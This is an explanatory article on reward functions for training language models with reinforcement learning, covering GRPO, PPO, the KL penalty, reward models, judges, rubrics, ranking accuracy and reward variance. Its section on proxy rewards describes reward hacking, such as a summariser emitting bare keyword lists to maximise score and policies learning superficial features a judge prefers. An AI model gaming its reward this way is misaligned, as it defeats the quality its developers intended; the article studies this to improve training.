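# Designing reward functions for language models: ranking responses, combining checks and normalising scores

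## How a score changes a language model

A reward function gives a numerical score to each response that a language model writes for a prompt. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers apply it late in training, after the model has learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a vast body of text and, usually, to imitate example answers to instructions. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score the model's own responses, whereas the earlier stages need text to copy. This makes it useful when nobody can supply the ideal answer but a person or a program can tell a better answer from a worse one.

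The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) dates the large-scale use of reinforcement learning on language models to OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, which learned from human preferences. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek reported large gains from very simple scores. Its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero skipped the imitation stage and trained on two mechanical checks, one for a correct answer and one for the required format. The model's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

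### One training step

Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, because it determines how probable each response to a prompt is. Given the prompt "What is 17 × 24?", for example, the policy writes a group of four responses, each with a few lines of working and a final number. It picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the responses differ. One ends in 398, one in 418 and two in the correct answer, 408. A small program scores each response 1 if its final number is 408 and 0 otherwise, so the scores are 0, 0, 1 and 1.

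A score alone gives no direction. Whether 0.7 is good depends on what else the policy might have written, so the training algorithm first turns each score into an advantage, a measure of how much better the response did than some baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, takes the baseline from the group itself:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

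Here r_i is the score of response i, r̄ is the mean score of the group and σ is the standard deviation of the group's scores. For the scores 0, 0, 1 and 1, the mean is 0.5, and every score lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Each wrong response gets an advantage of (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1, and each right one gets +1. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps the advantages in the same range whatever the scores' units, but it also changes how much easy and hard prompts count.

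Next comes the change to the model. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, reduces a whole family of algorithms to one expression, which for a complete response y_i to a prompt x reads:

$$\Delta\theta \propto A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and π_θ(y_i | x) for the probability that the model gives to the response. The gradient term is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that response more probable. The advantage multiplies this term, so a positive advantage moves the parameters in that direction and a negative one moves them in the opposite direction. The larger its magnitude, the further they move.

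Suppose a toy policy can write only the four responses above. It has one adjustable number for each response, and each response's probability is proportional to the exponential of its number. All four numbers start at 0, so each response has a probability of 25%. A small step raises the numbers of the two right responses by 0.1 and lowers those of the two wrong ones by 0.1. Each right response then has a probability of about 27.5% and each wrong one about 22.5%, so the probability of a correct answer rises from 50% to about 55%.

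In a real model, responses share parameters, so the step that makes one good multiplication more likely also changes the answers to thousands of other prompts. This is how the model learns general skills, but it also picks up whatever else the high-scoring responses had in common. GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage, so it reinforces a guess that leads to a right answer as much as it would sound reasoning. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide to a service the company is winding down, therefore advises developers to make their tasks guess-proof, for instance by turning multiple-choice questions into open ones.

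Actual runs repeat this step on a larger scale. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, sampling 512 responses at each step, 16 for each of 32 questions.

### The objective and the KL penalty

All these steps climb towards the maximum of one quantity, the objective:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ r(x,y) \right] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\left( \pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}} \right)$$

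The first term is the average score of the responses that the policy writes. The second is the KL penalty, which is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. The divergence is the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference, averaged over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as their probabilities move apart. The coefficient β sets the penalty's weight. Lambert explains elsewhere in the same textbook, also known as the RLHF Book, that a large β holds the model close to its starting point and a small one leaves it freer to increase its score.

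The toy policy shows how much β matters. It starts with right answers half the time, and right answers earn 1. A little calculus on the objective puts the best share of right answers at 1 / (1 + e^(−1/β)). With β = 1 that is 73%, so the penalty would stop the policy well short of always being right. With β = 0.1 it is above 99.99%. Multiplying every score by ten does the same to this optimum as dividing β by ten, which means that the scale of the scores is part of the design even when their order never changes. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels such a rescaling before the penalty enters.)

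Developers have moved towards weak penalties. DeepSeek set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty limited recent drift more than total drift from the original model. Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models now remove the penalty entirely. A weak or absent penalty does less to keep the policy near responses that its designers have seen and found acceptable, so more depends on the reward function.

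### PPO and the critic

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, gets its baseline from a critic. This is a second network, usually about as large as the policy, that predicts the score from the prompt and the response so far. If the critic predicts 0.6, a response that scores 1 has an advantage of roughly +0.4, and one that scores 0 has an advantage of roughly −0.6. PPO can therefore learn from a single response to a prompt. It can also give tokens in the same response different advantages, because the critic's prediction changes as tokens are added.

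PPO's value model takes extra memory and has to predict the final score from a partial response, which may be hard. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that in long chains of reasoning a model often retracts what it wrote earlier, so a partial response is a poor guide to the final score. In DeepSeek's comparison on a mathematics task, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at a common default setting, but nearly caught up after careful tuning of one parameter. DeepSeek invented GRPO, so an independent comparison would be useful, but even DeepSeek's results suggest that GRPO's advantage is mostly convenience.

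PPO and GRPO both use clipping to limit how far one batch of responses can move the policy. Once training has raised or lowered a response's probability by a set fraction of its value at sampling, further steps on the same batch stop moving it in that direction. Wolfe, in *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, observes that developers usually pair PPO with scores learned from human preferences and GRPO with scores from automatic checks, though either algorithm can use any score.

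### Where the scores come from

The cheapest way to score a response is with a programmed test. For mathematics, DeepSeek compared the final answer with a reference answer and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, it ran the code against test cases. These tests work only when a program can check the answer. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training data because their correctness was too hard to determine.

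For the helpfulness of a reply or the quality of a story, developers often train a reward model, a neural network that learns to score responses from pairs in which a person or an AI system has picked the better one. The link between choices and scores is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If a reward model gives responses y₁ and y₂ the scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that y₁ wins the comparison is

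$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

When two responses have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, a lead of 2 to 88% and a lead of 3 to 95%. Training fits these probabilities to the recorded choices by adjusting the network to minimise the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual winner. This value is 0.13 when the winner leads by 2 and 2.13 when it trails by 2.

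The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to both doesn't change the probability. Training on pairs from the same prompt therefore doesn't fix a zero point, and a 3 on one prompt may not mean the same as a 3 on another. The score also combines several features of a response into a single number, and the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness among them.

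A judge is a language model instructed to score a response or decide whether it meets a criterion, and it needs no such training. In an example from OpenAI, a judge grades a written explanation between 0 and 1, giving 0.5 to an answer that is partly correct but lacks key details. A programmed check compares a one-word verdict with the correct one, and the two scores count equally. Judges are flexible, but Yang and colleagues list known biases, including a preference for longer answers and sensitivity to the order in which answers appear.

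Developers can narrow a judge's discretion with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one prompt. For a question about a child's fever, a rubric might give 5 points for the correct dose of medicine, 3 for advice on when to see a doctor and 2 for staying under 150 words. A response that gives the correct dose in under 150 words but doesn't say when to see a doctor earns 7 points out of 10, or 0.7.

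### Proxy reward and intended quality

Each of these scores is a proxy reward, which stands in for an intended quality that nobody can compute. Suppose a company trains a model to summarise customer complaints and scores each summary by the share of the complaint's key terms that it contains. At first the scores rise from 0.5 to 0.7 and the summaries improve, because more of them name the product and the fault. Then the model starts producing a bare list of the key terms, which scores 1.0, but staff cannot tell from it whether the customer wants a refund or a repair.

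This is reward hacking, which means raising the proxy reward by exploiting its flaws, without the intended gain in quality. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which are worth more to the owner. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is not hackable in this example, because the uncounted kitchen can at worst offset one counted room and produce a tie.

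Such safety is rare. Skalse and colleagues proved that if a policy can mix its behaviours at random in any proportion, as language models do, every proxy is hackable unless it is constant or already ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. This result describes what could happen, but training may never reach the bad policy, and Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a case as reward hacking only when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the starting policy. By that definition, the complaint summariser might not be reward hacking if its starting policy was poor enough. Neither definition measures how much harm results. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes this about the first definition, since a hackable proxy may still produce a policy that does good.

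### What a reward function has to get right

Given the mechanics above, a reward function must meet three requirements, and it can meet one while failing another. It must score better responses above worse ones, because the sign of the advantage depends on the ranking. The difference between their scores must be larger than the noise in the scores. The scale of the scores must also keep updates stable and limit how much the model can gain by exploiting flaws in the reward function.

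A programmed test that compares text character by character has perfect separation and no noise, but it can rank responses in the wrong order. If the expected answer is "408", the test gives 0 to a correct response that ends in "408.0" and 1 to a muddled one that happens to end in "408". It makes the same error every time, so sampling more responses does not help.

The opposite case is a judge that ranks four responses correctly on average but squeezes them into a narrow band. Suppose that each single scoring can stray by 0.05 either way. One unlucky draw might look like this:

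| Response, best first | Judge's average score | Score in this draw | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.71 | 0.66 | −1.34 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.70 | +0.45 |
| C | 0.69 | 0.72 | +1.34 |
| D | 0.68 | 0.68 | −0.45 |

Dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies the noise in the scores along with the signal, so the best response can get the strongest push down. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that when all the responses in a group solve the problem, or none does, every advantage is 0 and the update contains only the KL term. The policy then learns nothing from the scores, even though they are correct.

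Scores can have the right order and clear separation but still be on a bad scale. Suppose four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 100, in the right order. The mean is 26.5, so without division by the standard deviation the top response would have an advantage of 73.5, compared with 0.5 for a right answer in the arithmetic example, and the update would be 147 times as strong. With the division, the advantages are −0.60, −0.58, −0.55 and +1.73. This keeps the update from being so large, but training still pushes the second-best response down almost as much as the worst. And if the 100 came from a phrase that a reward model overrates, training makes only the response containing that phrase more likely.

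## Ranking better responses above worse ones

Ranking accuracy is the share of response pairs that a reward function puts in the right order. To measure it, a tester needs pairs of responses to the same prompt and a trusted verdict on which response in each pair is better. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define it for a prompt x as

$$\text{acc}(r) = \mathbb{E}_{\{y,y'\} \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[ \mathbb{1}\big[ \text{sign}(r(x,y) - r(x,y')) = \text{sign}(r^*(x,y) - r^*(x,y')) \big] \Big]$$

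Here r is the proxy reward, r* is the intended quality and 𝒟 is the source of the pairs. The expression in the inner brackets equals 1 when both differences have the same sign and 0 otherwise. A tie in the scores therefore counts as correct only if the two responses are equally good.

In the unlucky draw from the previous section, the judge gave responses A, B, C and D, listed from best to worst, scores of 0.66, 0.70, 0.72 and 0.68. It ordered only two of the six possible pairs correctly, B above D and C above D, so its ranking accuracy was 33%, compared with an average of 50% for tossing a coin.

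When a reward function scores the worse response higher, the update favours that response. In a group of two responses, GRPO gives +1 to the higher score and −1 to the lower, whatever the gap. If a reward function orders 75% of pairs correctly, three updates out of four favour the better response and one favours the worse, so the net push towards better responses is half what a perfect ranking would give. This calculation assumes that every pair is equally important, which much of the recent research disputes. Accuracy also doesn't measure the distance between scores, and Razin and colleagues prove that training with even a perfectly accurate reward model is slow if its reward variance is low.

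### Checking a reward function against experts

*Graders*, OpenAI's guide to the scoring tools in its evaluation and fine-tuning services, describes a simple test for a grader. Experts rank several answers to one task, and the developer checks that the grader's scores put them in the same order. With three answers, a grader that scored at random would pass one such test in six, so a single pass is weak evidence that the grader works. It would pass ten in a row only about once in 60 million attempts.

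The guide recommends collecting answers from models and trusted experts, labelling each with the grade it deserves, and adding awkward cases as they are discovered. It also advises running several candidate responses through a judge to see whether its grades are stable.

The guide says OpenAI is deprecating its graders, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for those used in evaluation. Graders for fine-tuning follow a separate timetable. A customer's forum post, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, quotes an email from the company saying that existing active customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027. Developers can apply the ordering test to any reward function without this software.

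It is harder to decide which answers to put in the test. Almost any grader can rank an excellent answer, a passable one and a wrong one in the right order, but it may rarely have to do so during training.

### Why a benchmark score can mislead

During training, a reward function scores only responses that the current policy writes to the training prompts. Razin and colleagues point out that accuracy on other prompts and other models' responses may therefore be misleading. Suppose a reward model correctly orders 95% of easy pairs, in which one answer is plainly better, and 55% of close ones. On a benchmark with nine easy pairs for every close pair, its accuracy is 91%. But a competent policy, sampled several times on one prompt, mostly produces answers of similar quality. If nine in ten of those pairs are close, the reward model's accuracy falls to 59%. The mix of easy and close pairs also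 changes as the policy improves, so a test that was representative at the start of a run may not be at the end.

RewardBench was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after training.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one correct response above three faulty ones, which lowers the success rate of random guessing to 25%. A separate set of questions, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", has several equally good answers. On these, the reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without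 strongly preferring one right answer to another. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on *RewardBench 2* than on the original RewardBench.

Malik and colleagues then used the reward models in two ways. In best-of-N sampling, a policy writes several responses and the reward model picks one, without any training of the policy. The benchmark score predicted performance on the tasks well for this use, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models, each choosing among 16 responses.

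With PPO the relation was much looser. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same starting policy, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Poor reward models gave poorer results, but all those with benchmark scores between 49.8 and 68.5 gave about the same result, close to the 60.3 of a comparable model trained directly on preference pairs. Some reward models at the top of the benchmark hardly helped. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and these were built from a different one than the policy was. A mismatch between the reward model's training prompts and those used in PPO also made results worse.

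Malik and colleagues conclude that high accuracy is necessary for good training but "not sufficient". They recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's recipe to one's own base model and data rather than downloading the model itself. Their 17 runs all started from one 8-billion-parameter policy, so the exact plateau may not carry over to other models.

Later work has not closed the gap. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models and used another reward model to stand in for the intended quality. They measured accuracy on examples from the training set, which removes the mismatch in prompts. Even so, the correlation between accuracy and the gain in quality stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving more weight to responses that the policy was likely to write did not consistently help,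 so unrepresentative responses cannot be the whole explanation. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, claims a much higher correlation with both best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks achieve. But the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) still calls the relationship between accuracy and policy performance poorly understood.

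### The right choice for the wrong reason

Part of the trouble may be that a correct ranking can rest on a feature that has nothing to do with quality. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. One reply is sympathetic and uses bullet points, and the other is clinical. A judge correctly picks the sympathetic reply, but explains that the bullet points make it easier to read. This counts as a success when ranking accuracy is measured. If the judge's explanation reflects what drives its choices, a policy trained on those choices can earn reward by adding bullet points to any reply.

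Lai and colleagues compared two judges that write out their reasons before choosing. They used another model, Gemini 3 Pro, to check whether those reasons matched a reference explanation.

| Measure | Benchmark | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs ordered correctly | HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| | RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| | PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Correct choices with unsound reasons | HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 59.0% |
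| | RewardBench 2 | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| | PPE-Preference | 36.9% | 62.4% |

The two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, are indistinguishable on accuracy. Lai and colleagues used each to train a copy of Qwen3-8B under the same conditions. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

Across all the judges in the study, ordinary accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with results after training, depending on the benchmark. The correlation was 0.92 to 0.96 when a choice counted only if its reasons were also sound. These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because the study covers only a handful of judges, and their accuracies on HelpSteer3 all fell between about 73% and 76%, a range so narrow that accuracy could hardly predict anything. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference explanations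 that it then used for checking. The comparison of the two judges doesn't depend on the correlations, however, and it shows that near-identical accuracy can lead to opposite results.

### Why errors among the best responses matter most

Ranking accuracy also gives an error between two bad responses the same weight as one between two excellent responses. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that the second error does far more damage, and their argument starts from the objective with a KL penalty. For a fixed prompt, calculus gives the policy that maximises it. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another must bring no gain, which means that

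$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

has the same value for every response. Here π₀ is the starting policy, which also serves as the reference model. Solving for π gives

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(score/β). With β = 0.1, a lead of 0.1 in score multiplies a response's relative probability by 2.7, and a lead of 0.5 multiplies it by 148. Low-scoring responses become very unlikely, so mistakes in ranking them affect what the trained policy writes far less than mistakes near the top.

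Zhang and colleagues turn this into a theorem under two assumptions. They measure the intended quality of responses from 0 to 1 and assume that, for each prompt, the starting policy's responses are spread uniformly over that range. They also assume that the proxy reward is a function f of quality which may shuffle the order but leaves the scores spread uniformly too. The KL divergence of the trained policy then depends on β alone and is the same for every f. Its expected quality is a weighted average over the proxy's scores u:

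$$\int_0^1 w(u)\, q(u)\, du, \qquad w(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta} - 1)}$$

Here q(u) is the true quality of a response that the proxy scores at u, and w(u) is the weight on that score. Because quality is uniform, the average is also the win rate, the chance that a response from the trained policy beats one from the starting policy. The exponential in w(u) puts most of the weight on scores near 1. With β = 0.1, 63% of the trained policy's responses come from the top tenth of scores and less than 1% come from the bottom half.

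To see the effect, take a proxy that orders the better half of responses correctly but exactly reverses the worse half, and another that does the opposite. In both cases, a random pair falls inside the reversed half a quarter of the time, so both proxies have a ranking accuracy of 75%. The formula gives these win rates:

| β | KL divergence | Correct order | Worse half reversed | Better half reversed |
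|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 58% | 57% | 56% |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 81% | 79% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| 0.01 | 3.61 | 99% | 99% | 51% |

When the penalty is strong, the policy barely changes, so the proxy's errors have little effect. As the penalty weakens, the proxy that reverses the ranking of the worse half of responses does almost as well as a perfect one. When the better half is reversed instead, the win rate rises to about 63% and then falls towards 50%, because the policy concentrates on average responses that the proxy scores highly.

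Zhang and colleagues plotted such cases, varying how much of the ranking was reversed. A proxy that ranked only the top 10% of responses correctly, with the rest in the wrong order, still approached the best possible win rate once the KL divergence was moderate. When the top 40% were in the right order, even the lowest win rate they plotted was nearly as good as the best possible.

### What the theorem leaves out

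The assumption about true quality is fairly mild when the win rate is the goal, because any continuous measure of quality becomes uniform if one replaces each value by its percentile. The assumption about the proxy is more restrictive. Scores are not uniform if a check gives 0 to most responses and 1 to a few, or if half the responses tie on a rubric. If the proxy is a function of quality, two equally good responses must also get the same score. A reward model that overrates a particular phrase violates this, because it scores equally good responses differently depending on whether they contain the phrase.

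The theorem also describes a policy that has already reached the optimum. Training has to get there by sampling, and Shang and colleagues show that how it gets there can change which errors matter. They analysed the average update to a policy much like the toy one in the previous section, with a separate adjustable number for each response. The update changes each number in proportion to the response's probability times its advantage, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

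Suppose the best response scores 1 and has a probability of 1%, a mediocre one scores 0.8 and has a probability of 20%, and all the others score −1. The average score is −0.62, so the best response has the larger advantage, 1.62 against 1.42. But the policy produces the mediocre response twenty times as often, so the gradient on its logit is about 0.28, compared with 0.016 for the best response. The mediocre response soon takes up nearly all the probability. Shang and colleagues prove that training can then stall for an arbitrarily long time if the best response was rare enough at the start.

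If the reward function wrongly gives the mediocre response −1 as well, the average falls to −0.98, the mediocre response becomes slightly less likely, and only the best response gains probability. This ranking error speeds up learning. Shang and colleagues call such errors beneficial, and they also identify harmless ones. A response that scores below the policy's average generally gains no probability, so an error in its score rarely matters unless that response is the best one.

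Their guarantee that wrong scores for responses with a very low starting probability have a negligible effect holds only for a limited amount of training. The probability below which an error is harmless shrinks exponentially as training goes on. The best responses are usually rare, so errors in scoring them may do little early in a run and a great deal later, once the policy often writes responses of that quality. The result may therefore be consistent with that of Zhang and colleagues, although the two seem at first to conflict.

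Shang and colleagues used their theoretical analysis of which errors are harmless to build a modified accuracy measure. It does not count a wrong order as an error when every worse response scores below the policy's average. This measure usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with them also stayed below 0.4, so the analysis has so far improved the choice of reward models only modestly.

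### Rubrics that separate strong answers

Rubrics are especially likely to fail when ranking the best responses, because good responses tend to meet all the obvious criteria and get equal scores. A group in which every response has the same score provides no training signal for GRPO. Zhang and colleagues tried to fix this by refining each rubric using pairs of strong responses.

They first asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to write a rubric for each prompt, with criteria weighted from 1 to 3. They then showed it two answers from other models and asked it to find what distinguished them and revise the rubric accordingly. In the longer version, they scored a pool of answers with the current rubric, had GPT-4.1 compare the top two and revise the rubric, then repeated the cycle.

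One prompt describes a girl with chills, double vision and a swollen optic nerve. Two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnose a blood clot in a vein behind the eyes and call it an emergency, and each scored 18 out of 20 on the original rubric. Only one says that the patient needs an urgent scan to confirm the diagnosis. After GPT-4.1 added this and several other criteria to the rubric, the answers scored 25 and 22 out of 27.

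The policy was Qwen3-8B-Base, a small model that had not gone through the later stages of training. Zhang and colleagues trained it with GRPO on 5,000 health prompts and, separately, on 5,000 general ones. During training, GPT-4.1-mini checked which criteria each response met. The results below are win rates against Qwen3-8B, the fully trained version of the same model, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. "Good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" ones from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The "diverse" set came from 16 leading models.

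| Training method | Health win rate | General win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 5.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 25.8% | 35.9% |
| Original rubric | 21.7% | 31.3% |
| Refined on 1 good pair | 22.4% | 33.5% |
| Refined on 1 great pair | 26.5% | 36.8% |
| Refined on 4 great pairs | 31.4% | 38.7% |
| Refined on 4 great and diverse pairs | 34.4% | 39.7% |

Supervised fine-tuning on answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the original rubrics in both areas. The rubrics did better than fine-tuning only after they were refined on great answers. The full procedure raised the win rate by 12.7 points in health and 8.4 points in general tasks, although even the best policy lost most of its comparisons. With 1,000 test prompts, the sampling error on the difference between two win rates is about 2 points. The overall gains are much larger than that, but the 3-point gain in health when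 great pairs were replaced with diverse ones is not.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's preferences. The original rubrics agreed on 66.2% of pairs written by the weak starting policy but only 40.3% of pairs written by the stronger Qwen3-8B, partly because ties counted as errors. One good pair raised these figures to 67.9% and 42.2%, and one great pair raised them to 66.7% and 45.8%. The great pair thus improved agreement less on weak answers but more on strong ones, and it led to better results after training, as the theory predicts. However, higher agreement on strong answers did not always mean better results. Diverse pairs gave slightly lower agreement on strong answers than four great pairs (47.9% against 49.2%) but a higher win rate.

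The main weakness of the experiment is that GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results. Zhang and colleagues chose this deliberately, so that disagreement between two models would not obscure the effect of the answers used for refinement. This is reasonable when comparing one good pair with one great pair, since GPT-4.1 had the same role in both. Comparing further rounds of refinement is less fair, because each round gives GPT-4.1 another chance to add its own preferences to the rubric. The comparison with supervised fine-tuning favours the rubrics, because fine-tuning had no access to those preferences.

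Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows that this worry is justified. They trained ordinary reward models on GPT-4.1's preferences. Adding answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the training pairs raised the health win rate from 26.8% to 30.7%, but the score on HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by experts, stayed at 0.30. They suspect that the policy had learned superficial features that the judge prefers.

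The refined rubrics pass this outside check. The HealthBench score rose from 0.300 with the original rubrics to 0.351 with the fully refined ones, while supervised fine-tuning scored 0.300 in one of the paper's tables and 0.309 in another. In finance, the score on a similar expert-written test rose less, from 0.269 to 0.302. The general prompts had no comparable test, and the 3.8-point lead over supervised fine-tuning on them is small enough that GPT-4.1's bias towards answers that meet its own criteria could explain all of it.

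## How far apart the scores should be

The order of the scores determines which responses training makes more likely, and the distance between them determines how strongly. Suppose two judges each score four responses in the right order, so both have a ranking accuracy of 100%. Judge A gives them 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93, and judge B gives them 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. If the algorithm only subtracts the group mean, the best response gets an advantage of 0.015 from judge A and 0.5 from judge B, so training with judge B's scores reinforces it about 33 times as strongly.

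### Reward variance

Razin and colleagues measure this separation by the reward variance. For a policy π and a prompt x, it is the mean squared distance of a response's score from the average score:

$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi}[r(x,y')]\big)^2\Big]$$

It also equals half the mean squared difference between the scores of two responses that the policy writes independently:

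$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{y, y' \sim \pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

The second form shows that a gap between two scores adds much to the variance only if the policy is likely to write both responses. Even a wide gap between a brilliant answer and a terrible one adds almost nothing if the policy hardly ever writes either. If the policy writes the four responses above equally often, the reward variance is 0.000125 with judge A and 0.139 with judge B, about 1,100 times as much.

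It was already known that the gradient of the average score shrinks as the variance does. That alone would not prove that training is slow, because the gradient might grow quickly once the policy began to move. Razin and colleagues prove that it cannot, since the higher derivatives of the objective shrink too. The time T that the policy needs to improve by a fixed amount therefore has a lower bound:

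$$T \ge C \cdot V^{-1/3}$$

V is the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. The constant C depends on the size of the improvement, the weight of the KL penalty, the maximum response length and how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters. The bound applies to improvement in the intended quality as well as in the proxy reward. If every prompt were like the example, the minimum time would be about ten times as long with judge A as with judge B, because the cube root of 1,111 is about 10.4.

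A lower bound on time shows that progress is slow when variance is low, but it doesn't guarantee fast progress when variance is high. *MMR1* (2025) proves a partial converse for REINFORCE, a basic algorithm from which GRPO and PPO descend. It shows that the expected improvement is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance. This improvement is in the score used for training, so a flawed reward model with widely spread scores may just teach the policy the wrong behaviour faster.

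### A perfect ranking that teaches slowly

Ranking accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, so a reward model can order every pair correctly while giving nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write. Razin and colleagues prove that training with such a model can be arbitrarily slow. They compare it with a second reward model that scores one good response far above all the others but ranks those others in the wrong order. The second model's accuracy is at most 2 divided by the number of possible responses, which is practically zero. Yet the policy trained with it improves within a time proportional to 1/p, where p is the good response's starting probability. A policy that initially writes the response once in a hundred attempts learns quickly, but one that writes it once in a million may take 10,000 times as long.

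The best reward model also depends on the policy, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy. Suppose two reward models each give a high score to one excellent response, A for the first model and B for the second, and the same low score to everything else. A policy that sometimes writes A but almost never B will learn quickly from the first model and hardly at all from the second. The reverse is true for a policy that sometimes writes B but almost never A.

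The theorems simplify training in two ways. All of them assume infinitely small steps along the exact gradient, calculated from every possible response instead of a sample. The two comparisons between reward models also assume a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable number for each response, like the toy policy that multiplied 17 by 24. The lower bound on time doesn't assume a tabular policy and covers any model that writes token by token.

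These results are about how quickly the language model improves. Accuracy still affects where a long run ends up, because a less accurate reward model is usually easier to exploit. Accuracy also matters in best-of-N sampling, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice, however small the gaps between its scores.

### Testing the theory on language models

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on the language model Pythia-2.8B. They used ArmoRM, a strong existing reward model, to stand in for the intended quality, and trained five reward models on its preferences. The five differed in what share of their training pairs came from the policy itself rather than from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. A sixth reward function kept ArmoRM's order but squeezed its scores together. They put all the scores on a common scale, because multiplying every score by ten would otherwise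 raise the variance a hundredfold.

| Reward function | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

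They then trained the policy with each function for six passes through the prompts, repeating every run three times. The squeezed version of ArmoRM raised quality much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. ArmoRM's own scores defined quality in this experiment, but for the first couple of passes, even training on those scores raised quality more slowly than training on one of ArmoRM's imperfect imitations. The advantage faded with longer training, because quality levels off sooner under an imperfect reward model and may then fall.

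After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in quality. Accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of responses, had a correlation of −0.40, and the average of variance and accuracy had the highest, at 0.94. These figures are rough because there were so few reward functions. The negative correlation is also partly due to the squeezed model, which was designed to have perfect accuracy and low variance. Razin and colleagues warn that accuracy doesn't always correlate negatively with progress.

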